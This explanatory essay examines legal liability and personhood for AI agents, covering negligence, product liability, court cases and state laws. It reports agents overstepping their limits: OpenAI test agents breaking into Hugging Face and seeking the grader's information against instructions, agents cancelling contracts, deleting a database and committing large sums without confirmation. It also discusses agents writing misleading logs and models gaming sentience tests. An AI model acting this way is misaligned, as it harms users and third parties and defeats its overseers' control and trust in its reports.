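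Besides the FTC, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are now investigating the break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. For a negligence claim, management's decisions are the right focus, because investigators don't need to know why the agents sought information about the grader to judge whether staff should have ended the run.

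A victim can sometimes prove negligence without inside information. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior gives the example of an automated car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from that alone, because careful drivers rarely run red lights. Fault would be harder to infer if a purchasing agent picked an unreliable seller, since careful buyers do that too.

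### Defective products

Product liability concerns the state of the product when it left its maker. A product can be defective because something went wrong in manufacturing, its design is unsafe, or it came without adequate warnings. The victim doesn't have to show who at the company made the error, which helps when a harmful tendency arose in training and no employee chose it.

Lawyers often call this strict liability, but the name is misleading for design defects because many American courts require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This requirement brings back much of the negligence calculation. For instance, the developer of the purchasing agent could have made it stop before ending any contract. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot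 and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product claims could proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The European Union has settled that question by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Courts also presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

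Unforeseeability still helps a manufacturer, but much less than in negligence. In most cases the manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. National governments can also remove this defence for some products.

But the directive wouldn't help the office manager's company. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage or data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for work. A student whose AI agent deleted her family photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS, which lost a business database, could not. Businesses will still have to rely on contracts and national negligence law.

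### Employees and AI agents

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took every reasonable precaution. It may be liable even if it forbade the conduct. In an 1862 English case, a London bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but one driver obstructed a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had to pay because the driver was doing its work, though in a way it had prohibited.

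Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. eNCA quotes him as saying, "When an AI agent does it, the law treats it very differently". According to Voss, Weil compares the case to a nightclub's liability for its bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The OpenAI agents were more like the rough bouncer because they were working on their assigned test, though with methods they had been told not to use. If they had been employees, that prohibition would probably not have protected OpenAI from liability.

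An employer's liability for an employee's act depends on a wrong by the employee. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an AI agent can commit a tort only if it breaches a legal duty, and AI agents currently have none. A company therefore isn't liable for its agent's act on this basis, and the victim has to show that the company itself was careless or that another rule applies.

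*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) argues that courts should apply the employer's rule by analogy, making companies strictly liable for AI accidents. The analogy is attractive because it would prevent a company from reducing its liability by replacing a clerk with software that makes the same mistakes. But it is unclear who counts as the employer. A human clerk has one employer, who hires, pays and supervises him, while an AI agent has a developer, a deployer and a user. For the purchasing agent, the deployer is the best candidate, since the company put the agent to work in its own business and benefits from the savings. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the Hugging Face agents.

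### "The AI did it" as a defence

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to said the airline didn't give this discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

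In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Liability did not require that anyone at Air Canada had written the false sentence or known about it. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

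*Legal Framework for AI Agent Liability Remains Undefined* treats the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to assign responsibility for AI. It is only modest evidence, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. An airline clearly speaks to customers through its own website, but it is less clear that a company "does" whatever its agent does on somebody else's computer. A German court has since held Google liable for errors in the AI summaries it shows above search results. In a comment on the German ruling, reproduced in Willison's *AI and Liability* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that a company would be liable for a human writer's inaccuracies and shouldn't escape liability by using AI. Their argument is a good reason to change the law on AI agents where it differs, but it doesn't show that courts have already changed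 it.

California law now bars a defence like Air Canada's. AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. In a civil case, they can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else for part of it.

The law therefore bars one bad argument without creating any new liability. The purchasing agent's developer couldn't defeat a Californian claim by saying that the agent decided to cancel the contract by itself. It could still argue that careful testing would not have revealed the tendency, and if that were true, a negligence claim would probably fail. The two arguments are separate because a company may be able to foresee an action that nobody told the agent to take.

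### Should companies pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, a person who carries on an especially dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however much care they took. Traditional examples are blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Weil thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs with them. Hashim writes in *The AI slowdown is coming* that Weil argues for rules like those for keepers of wild animals. Voss reports that Weil would also require developers to carry insurance from the time they first use a model internally. That requirement is relevant to the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI hadn't yet released one of the models involved. Porcaro also favours treating advanced AI as an especially dangerous activity, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

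The main economic argument for strict liability is that negligence law lets careful companies leave other people to pay for some of the harm they cause. Suppose the purchasing agent's mistakes harm only other businesses, and confirmation catches three-quarters of them. The company spends $1,000 a year on confirmation, and the remaining mistakes cost those businesses an expected $1,000. If the agent saves the company $1,500 a year, the results are as follows.

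| Rule | Company's yearly cost | Cost to others | Company's gain from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Strict liability | $2,000 | $0, after compensation | −$500 |

The company takes the same precaution under both rules, because skipping confirmation would cost it $4,000 under strict liability. But under negligence it keeps using an agent that costs $2,000 a year in total and saves only $1,500, whereas it stops using the agent under strict liability. Strict liability also spares the victim from proving what a careful AI company would have done, which is difficult while the industry has few settled standards.

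Strict liability can also make the company give up an agent that is worth having. This would happen if the agent also gave customers $1,000 a year in benefits they didn't pay for. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

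Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas worries that varying state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) warns in reply, in *The Case for AI Liability*, that blocking state rules could replace early accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Immature norms are a problem mainly for negligence, since strict liability doesn't require a court to decide what reasonable care was. Frazier's concern about small developers applies to both, but more to strict liability, because a small company may be unable to afford insurance against losses it couldn't prevent.

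It is also unclear who should pay. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on a free model, runs it in another company's cloud and harms a third company. Making the business, the cloud company and the model's maker all strictly liable would compensate the victim, but the maker would have to pay for uses it couldn't control.

Strict liability seems most justified for testing models that can break into other people's systems. Such tests are uncommon, the risk remains even with good precautions, and the companies running them can insure against it. The case is much weaker for an office agent that buys paper. American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and unusual, and automated purchasing is neither. Even strict liability won't fully compensate victims if the damage exceeds what the company and its insurer can pay. ARI's *The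 Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) therefore considers no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. But a company may have little reason to be careful if its contribution doesn't depend on its safety record.

Congress may decide some of this. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On December 4, 2026, it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). Such a rule would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which had no contract with the developer about the test, but probably not a company whose own agent had cost it money. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs,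 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for new rules to make companies answer for how their systems behave.

### Who was driving?

Road traffic law has gone furthest in tying responsibility to who controls each step. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road, ready to intervene. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself.

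The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. If the car asks her to take over, she has a set period to do so, after which she is responsible for the driving again. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

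In Britain, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to wait while the manufacturer and the software developer argue over who was at fault, and the insurer can later recover the money from the party responsible.

Most automated driving still requires a person to watch the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These details come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which draws on reporting by Electrek. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode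 the car's cruise control.

In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million was more than $42 million (Marquette Law School, 2025). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct.

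The split shows that liability doesn't depend only on who controlled the last step. McGee looked away and pressed the accelerator, so he controlled much of what the car did. But Tesla had decided where Autopilot would work, how it would check the driver's attention and how to describe it to buyers. Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla said Autopilot was no substitute for an attentive driver but made bold claims about it elsewhere. A company that encourages people to stop paying attention can share the fault for the resulting harm.

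Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. The verdict could still change, because Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber objects that the verdict would give manufacturers a duty to add features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

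Autopilot as McGee used it wouldn't count as self-driving under the British Act, because he was supposed to be watching, so he would have had no immunity from prosecution. American prosecutors have taken a similar approach. After one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company, although investigators found that it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

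The British system works for cars because a regulator can test one well-defined task and because the car can signal the driver to take over. Office agents have no similar regulator or clear point of handover. The purchasing agent gave no notice when it moved between steps that people had set and steps that nobody had set. A rule that excused the user whenever the agent acted alone would require a reliable signal of when that was happening.

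### Liability by kind of interaction

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) tries to provide a general method for such cases. Yao classifies interactions with AI by how a person's plan relates to what the machine does, and matches each kind to an existing legal doctrine.

| Interaction | Example | Doctrine | Who mainly bears liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person controls each step | A calculator | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool is defective |
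| The person sets the goal and the AI picks the means | An agent that books flights | Rules on independent contractors | The developer or deployer, if the means were unauthorised and risky |
| The AI advises and the person acts | A lawyer who uses AI for research | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | The professional, or the developer if the product hid its uncertainty |
| The AI departs from the person's goal | A companion chatbot that drifts towards encouraging self-harm | An employee's departure from the job, and product liability | The developer |

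One of Yao's cases closely resembles the purchasing agent. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access to Davos doesn't authorise a five-figure payment. A developer or deployer that provided neither a spending cap nor a confirmation step may be liable, though Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited spending authority.

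Yao's most useful idea is to classify the harmful step instead of the whole incident. A court would ask whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals in the log connects that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take the step, and whether the step was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation. For the cancellation of the paper contract, all but the second question are easy to answer. The manager set a goal, the login allowed cancellation, and nobody confirmed this legally significant act.

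The question about subgoals is much harder. If the cancellation was a bad means of saving money on paper, Yao would apply the rules on contractors. But the agent had already bought the paper, so the cancellation could also be a new goal of tidying up the company's suppliers, and Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable. The agent might describe the step either way in its log, and a developer could train its agents to describe every step as serving the user's goal. A classification with such large consequences shouldn't depend on the agent's wording.

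Yao's analogies don't fully support the claim that existing law can already deal with AI agents. A client generally isn't liable for how an independent contractor works because the contractor is liable instead. An AI agent can't be liable, so Yao assigns liability to the developer or deployer, which requires a separate argument. Similarly, when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes, the employer usually isn't liable but the employee still is. Because an AI agent can't take the employee's place, Yao relies on product liability. A court would then have to find that the product was defective, and the law might not compensate a purely financial loss such as the cancellation fee.

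The scheme also adds little when one company is developer, deployer and user. OpenAI filled all three roles in the Hugging Face test, so there was nobody to share the responsibility with. The difficult question was whether OpenAI was liable at all.

The practical proposals don't depend on these analogies. Yao would require agents to ask before taking steps that are irreversible, expensive or legally significant, and to show how certain they are of their advice. Agents would also have to check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If a company's logs are missing or incomplete, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. This is sensible because the company most likely to be liable usually holds the evidence. Yao acknowledges that users may approve whatever appears on the screen out of habit, and that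 nobody has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases. Courts could adopt these safeguards gradually through negligence law, by asking whether each one would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

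## Why does looking as though it chose not settle a machine's legal status?

An agent that compares three sellers, explains why it picked the cheapest and later apologises for cancelling a contract looks very much like someone making decisions. Concluding that it is a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights or duties in its own name, takes two inferences. The first is that its behaviour shows it really chose, and the second is that real choice is enough to make something a legal person. Evidence about how the agent works can help with the first. The second is a matter of law, and courts have repeatedly rejected it without asking whether anything had chosen.

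### What an apology is evidence of

Google engineer Blake Lemoine made headlines in 2022 by saying that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings, according to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*. In the conversation he published, LaMDA generated the statement that spending time with friends and family made it happy, though it had no family. It produced this sentence because people often write such things when asked what makes them happy.

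The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a "gaming problem" in testing machines for sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain or pleasure. A system games the tests if it has no such experiences but draws on human writing to mimic behaviour that persuades people it does. The system need not intend to deceive anyone, according to an extract from their essay in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto. In another extract, published by LSE (2023), they add that persuading users it is sentient could help a system achieve many objectives it might have. For instance, a companion app trained to keep people talking may do better if its users think it would miss them.

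When a language model says it chose or felt something, that is weak evidence that it did. Models are trained on human writing, which includes many incident reports in which programmers explain a bad decision and apologize. When PocketOS's founder asked the agent why it had deleted his database, a confession was therefore the likely response, whether or not the agent had decided anything or regretted it.

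Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much such a confession is worth:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the behaviour if the state is real ÷ probability of the behaviour if it isn't)

Suppose an observer knows nothing about dogs and thinks there is a 10% chance that they feel pain, which is odds of 1 to 9. Someone treads on a dog's paw and it whimpers. If the observer thinks a dog would whimper 90% of the time if dogs feel pain and 5% of the time if they don't, the odds rise 18-fold to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Suppose the observer also thinks there is a 10% chance that a language model feels distress, and the model writes that it is distressed. Because of its training, it might write this 95% of the time if the distress were real and 90% of the time if it weren't, in which case the probability rises only to 10.5%.

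These numbers are invented, but the cases do differ, because nobody trained the dog on millions of descriptions of pain. The same calculation applies to denials. A developer can train a model to write that it is only a program and makes no decisions, and the model will then write this whether or not it is true. Andrew Ferguson's refusal to credit agents with desires is sensible caution about how they talk, but it isn't evidence that they have none.

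Conversation also encourages people to assume that one lasting individual did the choosing. Birch calls this the persistent interlocutor illusion. A user who chats with a model for a month has the impression of talking to a single partner, though a different computer may have produced each reply. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, argues that people can resist both the illusion and the inference from it to consciousness. It suggests training users and having models step out of character, but says these measures would probably not be enough if the problem is as bad as Birch fears.

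The gaming problem is less serious for tests that ignore what a model says about itself, such as rerunning the purchasing agent with a higher price. These tests can provide good evidence of choice in List's sense, though not in Keshet's. Inferring real choice from apparent choice is therefore uncertain but not hopeless, and a fluent apology is almost no evidence of real choice.

### Danaher's case for going by behaviour

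John Danaher, who described the retribution gap, thinks behaviour deserves far more weight. His paper *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* defends a theory he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that a robot can have significant moral status if its behaviour is roughly equivalent to that of something that already has it. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Moral status is different from moral responsibility, since a baby has moral status but is never to blame for anything.

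Danaher's argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's pain or pleasure. People infer these states from what others do and say, and they treat one another well on that basis. In a 2017 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, he argues that evidence from brain scans also rests on behaviour, because scientists find out which pattern of brain activity goes with pleasure by asking the person in the scanner what he is feeling. He concludes that if behaviour is good enough evidence for human beings, it is unfair to demand more from a robot.

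This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what goes on inside the machine. If a robot had behaved like a good neighbour for twenty years, anyone who wanted to scrap it for parts would need a better reason than that it was made of metal. Andrews and Birch partly agree. They write that if an AI system reproduced the organisation of a brain, the change from carbon to silicon wouldn't be an adequate reason to take no precautions. But they object that language models work quite differently from brains.

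In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), Jilles Smids argues that ethical behaviourism is strongest as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, people conclude that a whimpering dog is in pain because pain explains the whimper better than anything else. A robot's workings and its resemblance to a living body then matter, because they can supply a rival explanation for its behaviour. The gaming problem raises one such explanation, since training on human writing explains a model's apology equally well whether or not the model feels remorse.

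Danaher could point out that people also learn the word "pleasure" from others, but the person in the scanner has the same kind of nervous system as those who taught him the word, so he probably uses it for the same kind of state. For language models, Smids has the better argument. That argument would be much weaker against a robot that showed signs of pain without having learned from human descriptions of pain.

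Present agents may not pass Danaher's test. He thinks the threshold might not be very high, but the test covers everything a system does, not just its best conversation. An agent that apologises for a deletion and has no record of it the next day doesn't behave much like a remorseful person. An agent that did pass would gain moral status, but Danaher's argument doesn't show that everything with moral status is a legal person.

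### Who counts as a person in law?

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, sets out the two leading theories of legal personhood. The orthodox theory, which the American scholar John Chipman Gray stated in 1909, is that a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Personhood on this view requires no mind, and one philosopher describes it as an "empty slot" for lawmakers to fill. Gray discussed legal systems that had treated gods, animals and objects as persons.

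The orthodox theory fits some of the law badly. Statutes protect animals from cruelty, which seems to give them rights, yet judges say animals aren't persons. And if rights exist to protect people's choices, as some philosophers believe, newborn babies have no rights, though every court treats them as persons.

The legal scholar Visa Kurki proposes that legal personhood is a bundle of parts. The active parts include being able to make contracts, start lawsuits and be liable for harm. The passive parts include protection of one's life and liberty, the ability to own property, and not being property oneself. No single part is necessary or sufficient for personhood. The capacity to choose helps explain who gets the active parts, since very young children generally can't be liable for their acts, but it doesn't determine who counts as a person.

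| | Makes mature choices of its own? | Legal person? | Position in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Can contract, sue and be liable |
| Infant | No | Yes | Can own property and sue through a guardian |
| Company | Only through people | Yes | Can contract, sue and be liable |
| Ship | No | For some purposes | Can be the defendant in a maritime claim |
| Elephant | On much of the evidence, yes | No | Has protection from cruelty |
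| AI agent | Disputed | No | Has neither rights nor duties |

American slavery is a grave example of how far legal status can diverge from the capacity to choose. Enslaved people made choices, yet the law generally denied that they were persons while punishing them for crimes. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that Amy, an enslaved woman, was a "person" whom a court could punish under a federal law against stealing mail, but added that she was also property. This history is a reason not to treat a being's legal status as evidence about its mind, so a court's refusal to treat an AI agent as a person doesn't show that the agent can't choose.

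### Animals that choose

In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, took several photographs of himself with a camera belonging to the photographer David Slater. An animal rights group sued Slater on the monkey's behalf, claiming that Naruto owned the copyright. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court in California ruled against Naruto. The case ended before trial, so the judges assumed the facts in the complaint were true, including that Naruto had pressed the shutter on purpose. Because of an earlier case about whales and dolphins, they also accepted, reluctantly, that an animal could meet the Constitution's requirements for bringing a lawsuit. Naruto lost because Congress hadn't authorised animals to sue under the Copyright Act.

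The evidence of choice was better in the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. She had recognised herself in a mirror, which few animals do, and experts submitted statements about elephants' memory, planning and autonomy. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked for a writ of habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner challenge unlawful detention, so that Happy could move to a sanctuary. In 2022 New York's highest court refused by five votes to two. The majority didn't dispute that elephants are intelligent, but held that the writ protects human beings because they are human, and that an animal's capacity for autonomy doesn't decide whether the writ is available.

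The two dissenting judges thought that a court could extend the writ to an animal with Happy's abilities, as courts had once used it to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. Their view shows that a legal system could tie personhood to autonomy. But the majority's view is the law in New York, and Liebman reports that American courts have rejected animal personhood every time, most recently in Colorado in 2025. Some foreign courts have been more willing to recognise animal rights.

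An earlier New York court refused to recognize a chimpanzee as a legal person for a different reason, that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Liebman objects that infants can't bear them either. The objection is sound, and it applies to machines too. Since infants are legal persons, an AI agent's inability to pay damages or serve a sentence can't by itself rule out personhood.

Happy the elephant's proven ability to choose did not make her a legal person, so the appearance of choice can hardly be enough for a purchasing agent. Legal personhood doesn't depend on intelligence, since a day-old baby is a legal person despite being less intelligent than either. The agent's ability to read contracts and argue its case, which no elephant can do, therefore doesn't give it a stronger claim.

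### Stephen Thaler's machines

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has made courts consider machines that act alone. In 2018 he began applying for patents on a food container and an emergency light. He named DABUS, an AI system he owned, as their inventor and insisted that he had not invented them himself. He wanted to establish that machines can invent and that their owners can get the patents, but he wasn't seeking rights for DABUS.

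The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this means a human being, so they had no reason to find out what DABUS had done. They acknowledged that the case might seem to call for an inquiry into the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. IPBiz's *An inventor under US patent law must be a natural person* (2022) reproduces the passage in which they said they did "not need to ponder these metaphysical matters", because their task began and ended with the statute's definition. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

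In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court assumed that DABUS had created the products on its own, because Thaler said so and the patent office could not challenge his statement. Lord Kitchin noted that the truth of this claim had "never been investigated". The Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and he held that the rest of the act makes sense only if the deviser is a natural person. He stressed that the court wasn't deciding whether inventions made by machines ought to be patentable, which he regarded as a question of policy.

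Thaler argued that he should get the patents anyway because he owned the machine. Under the act, though, anyone other than the inventor must get the right to a patent from the inventor, as an employer does from an employee. DABUS was not an inventor and had no rights to pass on. Lord Justice Birss, a judge in the court below, agreed that a machine couldn't be an inventor, but he would have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly stated who he thought the inventor was.

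Thaler lost partly because of how he described his own role. Lord Kitchin said that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", the outcome "might well have been different". Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 2024, when it allowed an application that named Thaler as the inventor and mentioned that he had prompted DABUS. The same container, from the same machine, could therefore be patentable or not depending on what a person said about his part in designing it.

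Making DABUS a legal person wouldn't have qualified it as an inventor either, because legal personhood doesn't bring every legal role with it. A company is a legal person and can own a patent, but only a human being can be the inventor.

Thaler's copyright case followed the same course. He had applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he described on the form as "Created autonomously by machine", according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted that description and ruled that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. The judges had less statutory guidance than in the patent cases because, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out, the Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so they inferred the meaning from other parts of the act. For example, copyright usually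 lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to the author's widow or children, which makes little sense for a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but he raised this too late for the court to consider.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The court can still take up the issue in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026).

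Thaler has had little more success elsewhere. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) reports that an Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but this is weak support for machine inventors because its patent office checks only whether the paperwork is in order, not whether the application deserves a patent.

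In these cases, the judges in London and Washington assumed that the machine had created the work alone. They had no need to examine that claim, because they would have reached the same result either way. The cases are therefore not rulings that machines can't create anything, though people sometimes cite them that way, and they are not evidence that a machine ever has.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

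Some American states are legislating on the matter rather than leaving it to judges. At least nine state legislatures have passed or considered laws that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion article by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review. The laws and bills differ a good deal in what they deny.

| State | Progress | Effect |
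|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since July 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" for reading state statutes, after lawmakers removed an outright ban |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars courts, agencies and the legislature from granting or recognising personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in the state code |
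| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 but apparently did not become law | Would have denied personhood to AI and other inanimate objects |
| Ohio | Still a bill in June 2026 | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood |

The Tennessee entry comes from *HB 849* (2025) on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker. For Oklahoma, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring back some of his ideas in future sessions. It described a new law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations.

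AI was a side issue in the first of these debates. According to Liebman's account of the Idaho hearings, the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about farm animals and natural resources, though she also mentioned a planned brothel in Texas that would have given its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Because human beings are animals and companies are arguably inanimate, she revised it about a week later to say "nonhuman animals" and to protect existing companies. Utah's list of eleven categories of non-persons includes weather and astronomical objects, and Rost found the same categories in bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. It would be a mistake to treat such statutes as a considered judgment about artificial minds.

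The more recent sponsors do have a specific concern about AI. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Maynard wanted to stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability". The concern is reasonable, but these laws do little about it. No American court had recognised an AI system as a person, so companies could not have used AI personhood to avoid liability. Denying personhood also leaves open which human being or company should pay. In Utah, a purchasing agent can't owe anyone the $2,000 cancellation fee, because the statute denies AI legal obligations as well as rights. A court would still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user owes it. California's ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously addresses the sponsors' concern more directly, without mentioning personhood.

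Ohio's H.B. 469 would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. It would also declare them nonsentient, which is a claim about what machines are like rather than how the law should treat them. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, defended it by saying that being able to speak wouldn't make a donkey human. In News From The States, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship agree with that but object to settling by statute whether machines can have feelings.

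Claggett's donkey example is a good argument for treating legal personhood and sentience as separate questions. If the power of speech doesn't make something a legal person, a legislature can deny AI personhood without deciding whether it feels. The bill's declaration about sentience adds nothing to the rest of the bill and might turn out to be false.

Rost proposes that such laws should expire after, say, ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a scientific body's finding should trigger a review. He compares Britain's approach to animals, where a standing committee advises Parliament as the science develops. An expiry date makes sense for a law like Ohio's, which contains a claim that evidence could overturn. It matters less for Idaho's, which contains no claim about minds and which the legislature can repeal at any time. Opponents have had no success in court so far. The Nonhuman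 Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025, and a judge dismissed the case that May, ruling that it wasn't a dispute a court could decide.

### Where evidence about minds does matter

Whether a machine has moral status depends on what it is like, so a discovery about AI minds could change the answer even if no statute changed. Animal advocates disagree about which discovery would count. Steven Wise appealed to advanced mental abilities and autonomy, while Gary Francione thinks sentience is enough. If Francione is right, the ability to choose doesn't settle moral status. Nobody could be cruel to an agent that felt nothing, even if it selected suppliers for excellent reasons. People owe a baby a great deal because it can suffer, though it can't select anything.

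The evidence about machine sentience is thin. Rost writes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The survey measures researchers' expectations, which nobody can reliably check. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported finding structures inside a model that resemble representations of emotions and help cause its behaviour. Because the researchers didn't rely on the model's description of itself, their method avoids part of the gaming problem. As they acknowledged, the finding still doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a model might need to represent fear to write about frightened people.

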